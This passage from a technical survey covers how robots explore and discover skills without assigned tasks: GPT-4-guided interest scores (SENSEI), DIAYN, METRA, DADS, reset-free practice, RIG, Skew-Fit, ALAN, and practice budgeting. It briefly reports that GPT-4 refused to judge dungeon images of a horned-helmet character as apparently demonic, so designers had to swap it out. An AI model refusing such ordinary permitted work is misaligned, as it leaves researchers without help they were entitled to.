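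The evidence is stronger in MiniHack, a set of video-game dungeons where the learner had to fetch a key to open a door or a chest. Sancaktar and colleagues ran each method ten times. During free exploration, SENSEI solved both tasks by chance more often. A learner that later trained on the game's rewards also mastered the tasks faster with SENSEI's world model than with Plan2Explore's or with none. Starting with Plan2Explore's model was not consistently better than starting without one. Unlike the two earlier systems, SENSEI was not tested zero-shot on assigned tasks, which Sancaktar and colleagues left for future work.

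Like the tidiness score, the interest score had to be combined with disagreement. Without disagreement, the learner carried the key to the chest and stayed beside it without opening it, because standing there with the key scored as interesting and opening the chest ended the episode.

GPT-4's judgements were also noisy. For the desk, Sancaktar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 200,000 pairs from two camera angles, using a different version of the model for each angle. The two answers agreed on only 70% of pairs, and the rest were discarded. The method also depends on the images collected in the first round of exploration, and the researchers found that SENSEI partly reinforces the behaviour from that round. They suggest repeating the comparisons with images from SENSEI's own play, so that each new round uses a richer set of images.

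In a post about the work, Sancaktar (2025) reported a test in a much larger world, the video game Pokémon Red. Of three learners, only SENSEI won the first gym badge within two million steps. SENSEI received the game's rewards in addition to its interest scores, so the experiment shows that interest scores can speed up work on a known task but does not test whether they help a learner prepare for an unknown one.

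Vision-language models can also suggest what to try next instead of judging what has happened. *Imagine, verify, execute* presents an exploration system that works this way, but says the models' suggestions are often ungrounded, so it is hard to tell whether they are physically possible. SENSEI largely avoids this problem because GPT-4 compares only images of things that occurred.

### Are these still the robot's own interests?

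SENSEI's exploration is arguably no longer self-directed. GPT-4 learned from material that people produced, so its judgments of which images are interesting reflect human ones. In Robodesk, the designers also added their own preferences through the prompt, which told GPT-4 to count an image as interesting if the robot was holding or pushing something, pressing a button or opening the drawer, and as uninteresting if its arm was outstretched. These criteria are close to a list of the benchmark's tasks. A hand-written program that scored interest by similar rules also helped select the image pairs that GPT-4 saw. An entry built this way would probably have broken the REAL competition's rule against tailored rewards.

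Sancaktar and colleagues answered part of the objection by showing GPT-4 a picture of the desk and having it describe what would be interesting to explore there. It listed grasping, stacking, sorting and pressing buttons, and the robot that used this description touched the objects about as often as before. An engineer therefore doesn't have to write the list. The preferences are still human, though, and some have nothing to do with the task. GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge images of a dungeon character in a horned helmet, apparently because the character looked demonic, so the designers replaced it with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

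They reply more generally that a robot cannot know what is interesting before it has tried it, and that there is far too much to try. A robot at a desk could spend all its time moving its hand through every point in the air or hitting the desk at different speeds. All of this would be new, but hardly anyone would ever ask for it. Children have guidance when they explore, because they watch and copy the adults around them.

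This reply is hard to reject, because every rule for choosing what to practise contains a guess about $\tau(g)$. CEE-US already assumes the world consists of separate objects, and the tidiness formula assumes people like order. If people will assign the tasks, their preferences are a sensible source for a better guess.

Guiding play by a guess about what is interesting may narrow exploration too much. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of play in agents built on language models, argues that exploration without a fixed objective can lead to unexpected discoveries that make later achievements possible. It notes that systems in which language models generate goals and rewards are still largely organised around tasks, and proposes designing playgrounds for agents instead. SENSEI allows for surprises, but mostly in situations that already score as interesting. It could therefore overlook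 a two-millimetre nudge to a block, which is barely visible in an image but may determine whether a tall tower stands.

The drop in throwing success after tidier play is the clearest measure of how much a wrong guess can hurt performance. SENSEI has no comparable figure because its prompts had mentioned the keys, drawers and blocks used in its tests. A fairer test would use tasks chosen by someone who had not seen the prompts.

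The robot's owner can also have different preferences from most people. For example, GPT-4 might well rate an open handbag as more interesting than a closed one, even if the owner wants it kept closed. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that more meaningful exploration could also be safer, since aimless movement can break things, but their experiments did not measure damage.

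## Legged robots that discover movements without goals

Even on an empty floor with no objects to manipulate, a four-legged robot can learn movements such as walking, turning and crouching, which may be useful when it is later given a task. Skill discovery suits such a robot because it needs no goals, only movements that an observer can tell apart by looking at the robot's states. Each movement has a code $z$, for example a number from 1 to 8, which the controller receives in place of a goal.

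### Movements that an observer can tell apart

*Mutual information* measures how much the states $S$ tell the observer about the code $Z$:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing the robot, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With eight equally likely skills, $H(Z)$ is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, since three yes-or-no questions can identify one of eight. The mutual information is 3 bits if every skill leads to different states, because no uncertainty remains, and 0 if the observer cannot tell the skills apart.

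The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Diversity is All You Need*. Computing $H(Z \mid S)$ exactly would mean adding up over every state and skill, so DIAYN trains a classifier called the *discriminator* to estimate it. The discriminator's output $q(z \mid s)$ is the estimated probability that code $z$ is active when the robot is in state $s$. At every step, the robot receives the reward

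$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of choosing that code in the first place, here 1/8. If the discriminator can only guess, $q$ is also 1/8 and the reward is 0. If it gives the right code a probability of one half, the reward is 1.39, and if it is certain, the reward is $\ln 8$, or 2.08. (This is the same 3 bits, measured in nats.) On average, the reward never exceeds the true mutual information, so a robot that raises the reward is also raising a guaranteed minimum for $I(S;Z)$.

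Training alternates between the two networks. The program picks a code at random, and the robot acts on it for a whole episode. The discriminator then learns to predict the code from the recorded states, and the controller learns to reach states where the discriminator predicts it correctly. Both networks improve the same quantity, so training avoids much of the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

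Each code stays equally likely to be chosen throughout training. An earlier method also learned how often to use each skill, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon practised only a handful. It chose the skills that were already distinctive more often, so only those improved.

In simulation, DIAYN produced varied movements from this one reward. A two-legged robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line.

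### Eight ways of standing still

A robot can earn the maximum reward without going anywhere. Suppose each of the eight skills makes the robot stand still with one knee bent at a different angle, from 0 to 14 degrees in steps of 2. If the joint sensor is accurate to a tenth of a degree, the discriminator identifies every skill, and the robot earns the maximum of 2.08 at every step. Walking in eight different directions cannot earn more, and would probably earn less at first, because all eight walks begin in the same place and pass through similar leg positions.

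Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. Their remedy was to add a reward for acting as randomly as possible within each skill:

$$H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The last term is the randomness of the actions $A$ for a given state and skill. If random movements make the knee wobble by 5 degrees, poses 2 degrees apart overlap and the discriminator starts to confuse them, so the skills have to use poses that are further apart. This helps, but a robot can separate its poses a little more without taking a step.

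In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, to perform 100 skills, and varied the discriminator's inputs. To measure how varied the movements were, they ran each skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each velocity and tilt reading into 50 bins, and calculated the average share of bins the robot reached.

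| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9% |
| Velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocities, tilt and joint readings | 22.2% |
| The same readings, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The single discriminator with all the readings raised the reward fastest and covered the least. Most of its skills stood still in different poses.

In the version with three discriminators, one receives the velocities, another the tilt and the third the joint readings, and the robot's reward is the average of their three scores. With 100 skills, each score can be at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6. A robot that only stands still in different poses has the same velocity under every code, so the velocity discriminator adds nothing and the robot has to move to get an average above 3.1.

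Cui and colleagues report a relative gain of 18.3% over the best single discriminator, which is 9.1 percentage points. They give one figure per version and no range across repeated runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though the drop to 22.2% is too large to dismiss easily. They then ran the skills on a physical A1 robot and describe the execution as reliable, but they give no measurements.

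A robot can also choose among ready-made movements. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, gave a simulated fruit fly seven of these, including walking forward, turning, stopping and grooming. Of the 20 intrinsic motivations tested, DIAYN gave the closest overall match to the turning behaviour and brain recordings of real flies. This match doesn't show that DIAYN's skills would be useful to a robot's owner, but it suggests that DIAYN's trouble with trivial poses depends heavily on which actions and sensor readings the designer provides.

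### METRA rewards distance

Mutual information has no notion of how far apart two states are. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced it with an objective that does. METRA trains a network $\phi$ that turns each state into a point in a small learned space, often with just two dimensions. The code $z$ is now a direction in that space, and the reward is how far the latest step moved the robot in that direction:

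$$r = \left(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\right)^{\top} z \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Without the limit on the right, the network could increase the reward for the same movement just by scaling up its outputs. With the limit, each step covers at most one unit in the learned space, so the distance between two points there cannot exceed the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. LEXA used a similar temporal distance to measure how close it was to a goal image.

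Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps. A robot that bends its knee for five steps and then stands still can earn at most 5, because $\phi$ stops changing once it stands still. A robot that walks steadily away can earn up to 200. The rewards add up to the net distance covered, so walking back and forth to the same spot earns nothing. The robot can get from any leg pose to any other in a few steps, while crossing a room takes many, so training uses the few dimensions of the learned space to represent the robot's position on the floor.

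Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and scenes. Only METRA learned to make a quadruped and a humanoid travel in varied directions from camera images alone. Methods that seek out unfamiliar states mostly produced chaotic movement in these two robots, since a body with many joints always has another combination of angles to try.

The learned space also lets METRA reach goals zero-shot. To reach a goal $g$, the robot computes the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$ and uses it as the code. On five goal-reaching tasks, METRA outperformed LEXA, which did reasonably well on three but struggled with a four-legged body and the humanoid.

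To get these results, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the robot could infer its location from the images, which a plain kitchen floor would not allow. METRA treats distance as the same in both directions, so if knocking a cup off a table takes 5 steps and putting it back takes 100, the learned distance between the two states can be at most 5. METRA also needs many steps of experience to learn, which is a much bigger problem on a physical robot than in simulation.

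### A physical quadruped in 2020

Skill discovery had reached real legs three years before METRA. Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained D'Kitty, a low-cost quadruped with 12 joints, using a method called DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills). DADS measures how much the code tells an observer about the robot's *next* state, when the observer already knows the current one:

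$$I(S';Z \mid S)$$

A robot gains nothing here by holding a different pose for each skill, because an observer who knows the current pose can predict the next one without the skill's code. The skills have to change something in a predictable way. The designers can also restrict the calculation to chosen readings, such as the robot's position on the floor, so that the skills differ in where they take the robot.

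To save time on the hardware, Sharma and colleagues reused old recordings instead of discarding them after each update. The reward depends on a network that changes during training, so they recalculated the reward with the latest network each time they reused a recording. In simulation, this took as little as a quarter of the experience the original method needed. They also collected data on several robots at once. The physical quadruped learned to walk with various gaits and orientations without a task reward.

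To calculate its reward, DADS trains a network that predicts where each skill will take the robot. The same network can then be used for navigation without further training. Given a destination, a planner uses the predictions to compare sequences of skills, such as two seconds of one and then three of another, and picks the sequence predicted to end closest to the destination. A planner that chose individual joint movements would have to plan many more steps ahead, since each skill consists of many such movements.

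### Excluding falls and damaging movements

DADS, DIAYN and METRA have no term for whether a movement is gentle or stable, so they can reward a robot for falling on its face if no other skill looks like it. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) describe the 2020 skills as relatively simple and marred by undesirable motions. They also note that skill discovery often produces movements too aggressive for hardware.

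Cathomen and colleagues used ANYmal-D, a larger quadruped. They split its state into parts, such as position, height and heading rate (how fast it turns), and gave each part its own code. An operator can then combine skills, for example by making the robot crouch and rotate at once. To restrain the movements, they penalised every skill for high joint torques and speeds and for exceeding the joint limits. They also added a separate *style* reward for neutral behaviour, such as standing still in a stable posture. The controller receives the weight of this reward as an input, so an operator can increase it to keep the robot close to safe behaviour or reduce it to let the robot move freely.

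The researchers tested the style reward in simulation by setting its weight to zero, which presumably left the penalties in place. The robot's thighs touched the ground or another surface in 4.04% of steps without the style reward and 0.03% with it. The reward also reduced contacts with the main body from 0.46% to zero and made the skills easier to tell apart, so in this experiment greater safety did not reduce variety.

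Cathomen and colleagues then compared several ways of discovering skills. They used a reward to train a second controller to choose among the finished skills and guide the robot over rough terrain to points up to 15 metres away within 30 seconds. In the table, higher diversity figures mean the skills covered a wider range.

| How the skills were learned | Diversity of position | Diversity of heading rate | Goals reached | Body collisions |
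|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, one code for both | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% | 0% |
| METRA, one code for both | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% | 38% |
| DIAYN for each separately | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% | 0.1% |
| METRA for each separately | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% | 59% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading rate | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% | 1% |
| Hand-tuned walking controller | – | – | 87% | 5% |

METRA's skills travel far but turn little, while DIAYN's turn well but hardly travel. Combining the two methods gives skills that are good at both, though not the best at either, and the combination reached nearly as many goals as the hand-tuned controller. Results for the combination and the hand-tuned controller each varied by more than 40 percentage points between runs, so their ranking means little. The gap between 80% and 3% is much more convincing. It also shows how much the result depended on designers knowing which parts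 of the state to train for distance and which for distinctness.

All of this training took place in simulation, and the finished skills ran on the real robot without retraining. Initially, the robot kept performing its first skill and did not switch when the code changed. Changing the code several times within each training episode solved this.

The style reward protected the robot's body but not its surroundings. When Cathomen and colleagues added a 10-kilogram box and rewarded variety in the box's position, the robot seldom learned to walk to the box first, and its pushing skills often relied on forceful collisions. The robot also did not learn to avoid obstacles in a simulated area full of them.

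Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) went further in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* by training directly on a physical robot, a Unitree A1. Their system, URSA, used five hours of real experience and a world model for imagined practice. URSA rewards forward speed and stability in every skill, so its exploration is not fully free.

URSA describes a skill by the robot's average behaviour. If the description is based on foot contacts, for instance, a gait with the left feet on the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30% would be a kind of limp. In the main experiment, a network compressed joint angles and body height into two numbers, so nobody had to define the skills by hand. The system stores up to 4,096 descriptions. When the store is full, it adds each new description and removes whichever is closest to another, which spreads the collection out. It never adds a description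 from an unsafe state, which the designers defined as one where the robot isn't upright.

The controller's training objective balances three aims:

$$J = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\,V \;-\; \lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\,(d-\delta) \;-\; \lambda_2\, C$$

$V$ is the expected reward for moving forward, $d$ is the distance between the robot's average behaviour and the requested skill, $\delta$ is the permitted distance, and $C$ is the expected cost of unsafe states. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the system adjusts them for each state and skill. If a skill is likely to make the robot fall, $\lambda_2$ rises towards 1 and the first two terms disappear, so the robot learns only to avoid unsafe states. Once the skill is safe, $\lambda_2$ falls and $\lambda_1$ becomes the larger weight, so the robot learns to perform the requested skill. Once it can perform the skill,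 both weights are low and it learns to move forward faster.

This is weaker than a ban on falling. $C$ is a learned estimate, and the robot has little experience to base it on early in training. $C$ is also a total over time, so upright moments can offset falls. If a designer scored each upright moment as −0.1 and each fallen moment as +1, ten upright moments would cancel out one on the ground. The formula alone does not prevent this, though a careful choice of scores can.

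Grillotti and colleagues tested the collection of skills by disabling joints and whole legs. The robot searched for a skill that still worked, and in one case recovered within eight attempts. In three of five kinds of damage tested on hardware, URSA did better than a robot that had learned a single gait, although with only two runs per method. In simulation, it beat every competing method in five of nine kinds of damage. When entire legs failed, a competing method with just eight skills, all close to the best possible speed, often did better. A varied set of skills evidently gives some protection against damage, but a robot that has lost a leg may need a strong gait more than an unusual one. The robot also needed a person to return it whenever it left the training area.

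### The best start for the worst task

Each of these experiments tests only a few tasks, so none can show that discovered skills prepare a robot well for tasks in general. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) approach the problem mathematically in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each controller by the share of time it spends in each state. A task is a reward for being in certain states, and the best controller for a task earns the highest average reward.

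They first prove that every skill that maximises $I(S;Z)$ is the best possible controller for some task, but that in general these skills do not include the best controller for every task, however many codes the designer allows. Outside special cases, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states. A world with 10 states and 4 actions therefore allows at most 10 skills, but can have up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, different best controllers. A robot that simply picks its highest-scoring skill will therefore fall short on many tasks.

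The positive result concerns the *average* of the skills, meaning the share of time the robot spends in each state if it keeps choosing a skill at random and running it. Call this starting distribution $\rho$. After someone reveals the task $r$, the robot adapts to a new distribution $\rho^*$. It pays for whatever reward it still misses, its *regret*, and for how far it had to move from its starting point. The theorem states that

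$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^*}\left[\text{regret}_r(\rho^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\right] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how different two distributions are. On the left, the designer picks the best starting point, an adversary then picks the worst task for it, and the robot adapts as well as it can. The best starting point is the average of the skills.

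Suppose a robot can stay in the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom, and walking between them takes no time. Skill discovery finds three skills, one for each room, so a robot that averages them spends a third of its time in each. If the task rewards only one room, adapting fully from this average requires a change of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, measured by KL divergence, whichever room it is. A robot that started with 80% of its time in the kitchen and 10% in each of the others would need a change of only 0.22 for a kitchen task but 2.30 for a bedroom task, so its worst case is more than twice as bad. The mutual information of the three skills is also $\ln 3$, as the theorem requires.

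The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the state. It can be extended to rewards for actions by including the previous action in the state. It also assumes that the robot finds the true maximum of $I(S;Z)$ and that different skills share no network weights. The strongest assumption is that the robot adapts by changing its distribution over states directly and exactly, without collecting data or working out which weights to adjust. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised and somewhat unrealistic. For example, the theorem does not cover the fine-tuning in the 2018 experiments, which started from the weights of the single highest-scoring skill.

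The theorem also doesn't justify the eight standing poses. It assumes the robot can choose any possible controller, without being limited to eight codes, so its optimal skills have to account for distant states as well as nearby ones. Those skills also prepare the robot for the worst possible task, whereas Cartoni and colleagues' objective averages over the tasks people are likely to set. An owner who asks for kitchen jobs nine days out of ten would be better served by the robot that started in the kitchen.

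## Physical robots that practise unattended

A legged robot that practises on an empty floor mostly needs someone to bring it back when it strays, but a robot arm moves objects, and someone has to put them back when they fall out of reach. If the kitchen robot knocks its only cup off the table in the morning and nobody is home all day, it can't practise with the cup for the rest of the day.

Most of the simulated arms described so far could be reset automatically, and even REAL-X, which couldn't, had motors that never wore out. A physical arm makes one attempt at a time, usually lasting several seconds, and every attempt wears its motors and gears. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue that on many physical tasks, having to stop collecting data while a person resets the robot or its surroundings is a bigger problem than collecting it slowly.

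### What a robot loses without resets

As in the REAL benchmark, every push changes where the next one starts. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a similar effect on a small physical arm that had learned to put a cube in a tray from human demonstrations, all of which began with the arm in the same home pose. The controller succeeded on the first try when run on its own, but it failed all five attempts in continuous practice because each attempt began wherever the arm had ended the last one. Returning the arm to its home pose between attempts fixed this, but took about five seconds each time.

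A robot can also see too few starting situations. In one simulation by Eysenbach and colleagues, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup. A learner that never reset caught the ball and kept it in the cup, since that earned the most reward. It got no more practice at catching, so it failed when it later had to start with the ball below the cup.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested how going without resets affects learning on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object into a given position. With the object's exact position as input, the learner needed about 200,000 steps of experience with resets and 500,000 without. With camera images as input, it needed 800,000 with resets and never succeeded without them.

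Even when training without resets seemed to succeed, with the object staying close to its target, the finished controllers did poorly from other starting positions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reset also gives the learner information about the task, by showing it the positions it will have to succeed from.

### Learning to undo

Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return everything to the start. The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy, which may take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

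$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

$Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the reset policy's expected reward after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold $Q_{\min}$ of 0.4, the robot would make a push in the middle of the table with an estimate of 0.9, but would switch to the reset policy instead of making a push near the edge with an estimate of 0.2. As the reset policy improves, the estimates rise and the robot can try more actions. If the reset policy fails to restore the starting state after a set number of attempts, the robot calls a person.

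In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut calls for human help by 78% without lengthening training. On a simulated arm that pushed a puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many calls.

All of this took place in simulation. The estimates are least reliable early on, when the robot has seen few accidents, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of estimators. A cautious designer can then block an action if any one estimate falls below the threshold. The check covers only what the reset reward measures. If the reward measures only the cup's position, a chipped cup back in its place counts as a successful reset.

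Zhu and colleagues argue that always returning to one starting point produces a controller that works only from there. They instead alternated the task controller with a second one that was rewarded only for novelty, using the score based on a frozen random network. The second controller moves the object somewhere unusual, and the task controller has to recover. Using this method and a network that compressed the camera images, a physical three-fingered hand learned several skills without human intervention.

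A person can also choose tasks that undo each other, such as putting a cube in a tray and taking it out again. Telrandhe and Sharma describe a 2021 system by Gupta and others that used such tasks to train a physical robot hand for more than 60 hours without human resets.

All three approaches help a robot to keep practising, but people still have to specify the tasks first.

### RIG and its imagined goals

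*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), one of the first systems that let a physical arm choose its own goals as images.

Raw pixels are a poor measure of how close the robot is to a goal image. Once the cup in the camera image no longer overlaps with the cup in the goal image, the pixels differ by about the same amount whether the cups are 10 cm or 40 cm apart. RIG therefore first collects images during random movement and trains a variational autoencoder, which REAL-X also used, to compress each image into a short list of numbers $z$. Training also pushes these lists towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a new list drawn at random from it usually corresponds to a plausible image that the camera may never have recorded.

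To practise, the robot draws such a list $z_g$ as its goal and tries to reach it. The reward is the negative distance between the two lists:

$$r = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert$$

If the current image compresses to (0.2, 1.0) and the goal is (0.5, 0.6), the distance is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$, so the reward is −0.5. Computing the reward requires no further movement, so the robot can score an old recording against a substitute goal and learn about one imagined position from a push that missed another. About half of these substitute goals are newly imagined, and the rest are situations that the robot reached later in the same attempt.

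A physical Sawyer arm learned to reach positions shown in images after 10,000 steps, or about an hour. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 steps, or about two and a half hours at the same pace. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that used pixel distances.

The tester supplied these goals after practice, so RIG learned before it was given a task. But the robot could do little with its puck except push it, so the later task was easy to anticipate.

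Some imagined goals are impossible to reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG assumes the robot can always reach anything it has seen before. If someone replaces a red cup with a blue one, the kitchen robot may keep trying to reach goals that show the red cup. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) adds that sampled goals can be physically implausible.

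### Skew-Fit and the door that stays closed

Another weakness is that RIG's goals resemble what the robot has seen most often. A robot that moves at random in front of a door rarely opens it, so nearly all its images show a closed door. It then sets a closed door as its goal, which it achieves without moving the door.

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, corrected this by giving rare images more weight:

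$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $q(s)$ is the estimated probability of image $s$ under the robot's current goal distribution. Suppose 95 of 100 stored images show a closed door and 5 show an open one, and $q$ is 0.95 for closed and 0.05 for open. With $\alpha = -1$, the closed images have a total weight of 95 / 0.95 = 100, and the open ones have a total weight of 5 / 0.05 = 100. The robot then chooses an open door as its goal half the time instead of one time in twenty.

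Estimates of rare probabilities are unreliable, so a designer can choose a milder setting. Pong and colleagues used $\alpha = -0.5$ for their physical door, which in this example would make an open door the goal about 19% of the time. Practising that goal produces more images of open doors, which are used in the next round. Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rounds spread the goals evenly over all the states the robot can reach.

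They compared RIG with and without this weighting on a physical Sawyer arm. With it, the arm opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%. Without it, the arm only began to open the door after five hours. Nobody returned the arm or the door to a starting position between attempts.

The hours are impressive for 2019, but they come from one training run per method. The set-up also made resets unnecessary, since a hinged door can't fall out of reach. The arm moved within a cube 10 cm on each side that contained little besides the door. Skew-Fit later reached almost none of the test goals in LEXA's simulated kitchen. Spreading goals evenly over images works well when one rare event matters, but much less well when most rare images show only an unusual arm pose.

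### ALAN looks for changes outside its own body

LEXA had the same trouble with arm poses on a real robot. Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) tested it in *ALAN*, using a Franka arm in front of two play kitchens, each about a metre wide, deep and high. The arm filled much of the camera image, so LEXA's explorer collected data mainly to improve its predictions about the arm.

ALAN, its successor, first uses a segmentation network trained on 200 images to mark the robot arm's pixels so that it can ignore them. It then compares each image with the first one of the attempt and maps the pixels that have changed. It uses the first image rather than the previous one because objects move too little between consecutive frames for the difference to be reliable.

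The robot's world model learns to predict this map. A planner chooses actions that should change a lot of the scene, and also actions for which the models in an ensemble make different predictions about what will change. Opening a cabinet still changes a lot of the scene after the robot has done it repeatedly, but by then the models' predictions differ little.

The last part is an object detector. Before each attempt, the robot uses it to move its gripper close to an object, so it wastes less time in empty space. To compare methods, Mendonca and colleagues chose the object themselves and kept it the same for a whole run. They gave LEXA the same starting positions.

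The robot explored six objects, making 100 to 150 attempts per object, each 20 steps long. A person intervened only for safety or when the robot could not recover an object, such as a fallen knife. The paper does not report how many hours this took or how often a person intervened.

Afterwards, Mendonca and colleagues showed the robot goal images of an open cabinet, an open fridge, an open shelf or a lifted knife. The robot searched its recordings for the two attempts that best matched the image, refined their actions with its world model, and tried each five times. The table gives the success rates.

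| Method | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for change only | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| ALAN, change and disagreement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Much of the improvement evidently comes from ignoring the arm's own motion. Disagreement mattered most for the knife, which needs a precise grasp. The smaller differences mean little, since each figure comes from ten trials of only two recordings. The 50% for the fridge could mean that one recording worked every time and the other never did.

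ALAN needed only 2,000 to 3,000 steps per object, but it did not learn a general controller. It mostly repeated its best recordings, and the researchers left a policy for arbitrary goals to future work. ALAN's reward also favours large changes of any kind, including ones an owner might not want. For example, the researchers counted knocking over a pot as a success during exploration.

### What an attempt costs

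RIG, Skew-Fit, ALAN and the physical quadruped that learned with DADS all practised before anyone assigned them a task, but none accounted for the resources each attempt used. Two studies from 2026 do account for the resources used in practice, but both start from tasks that people have already specified.

Telrandhe and Sharma built a 3D-printed arm with six motors and gave it two controllers, one to put a cube in a tray and one to take it out. Both had learned from demonstrations, and neither changed during the experiment, so the study measures what practice costs without testing what a robot learns from it. For every attempt $n$, a program recorded the time $t_n$, the total joint movement $d_n$ as a stand-in for wear, and the number of human interventions $h_n$. They propose choosing attempts to maximise

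$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n \left(G_n - \lambda_t t_n - \lambda_d d_n - \lambda_h h_n\right)\right]$$

$G_n$ is the competence gained from an attempt. When the controllers don't learn, it is instead 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The three weights $\lambda$ express how much the owner minds each second of robot time, each degree of joint movement and each interruption.

In the first ten-minute session, the robot succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts, but the failures took up 56% of the controllers' running time. Near the end, the gripper twice stopped just above the cube. The program would have kept retrying, at 48 seconds per attempt, because it attempted whichever task the cube's position allowed and called for help only if the cube was out of reach.

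Telrandhe and Sharma tested a remedy, calling a person after two failures in a row, against the original rule over 51 minutes of robot time. The retry limit didn't help. The success rate was 66% with it and 79% without it, and failures took up 36% of the running time with it and 27% without it. With only five sessions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The limit probably helped so little because calling a person is worthwhile only if a fresh start improves the odds, and here it apparently didn't. In the logs, the next attempt after a failure to put the cube in the tray succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% for all such attempts.

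A rule that compared the time a reset takes with the time it is expected to save would have detected this. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, and a success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If the two kinds of time are worth the same, a reset must raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to save as much time as it takes. Telrandhe and Sharma replayed the recorded attempts and found that the estimated gain was negative at all ten points where the rule could have requested help. They have not yet run the rule on the arm, so its advantage over simply retrying is still hypothetical.

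### Choosing what to practise under a limit

In *Deliberate Practice*, Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026) ask which skills a robot should practise if it knows in advance how many attempts it has. Their physical robot could make either toast, for a reward of 1, or oatmeal, for a reward of 2. Toast required learning to press the toaster lever, and oatmeal required learning to open and close a microwave. The robot practised making toast when it had 30 attempts and oatmeal when it had 60.

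The robot practises in rounds of six attempts, each with different settings for the movement and its force, and uses the best three to choose the settings for the next round. Thirty attempts allow five rounds for one skill, and 60 allow about five rounds for each of two skills. The researchers limited the forces the arm could try so that it could explore safely.

Vats and colleagues use a small example to explain why a robot can't just practise whatever helps most right now. An easy plan needs one skill and earns a reward of 1, while a better plan needs two skills in sequence and earns 4. Each skill starts with a 10% success rate, each practice attempt adds 10 percentage points to that skill's rate, and the robot has 20 attempts.

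One attempt at the easy skill raises the expected reward from that plan to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. One attempt at either of the harder skills raises the expected reward from the plan that needs both to only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A greedy robot therefore practises the easy skill until it is perfect, which takes nine attempts. After that, no single attempt at a harder skill can raise the other plan's expected reward above the guaranteed 1, so the remaining eleven attempts add nothing. Nine attempts at each of the two harder skills would have given a reward of 4.

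To avoid this trap, the algorithm predicts how competence will grow with practice:

$$p_u(b) = \min(1,\; p_u + \Delta_u b)$$

Here $p_u$ is the current success rate of skill $u$, $\Delta_u$ is its improvement per attempt, and $b$ is the number of attempts. The algorithm starts with a rough guess for $\Delta_u$ and updates it as the robot practises. It then searches over all ways of dividing the budget and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

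In a simulated tidying task, using the bottom drawer earned the most reward but required the most learning. The robot practised using the top drawer when it had 100 attempts, the middle one when it had 150, and the bottom one when it had 250. The competing methods practised the easiest plan however many attempts they had.

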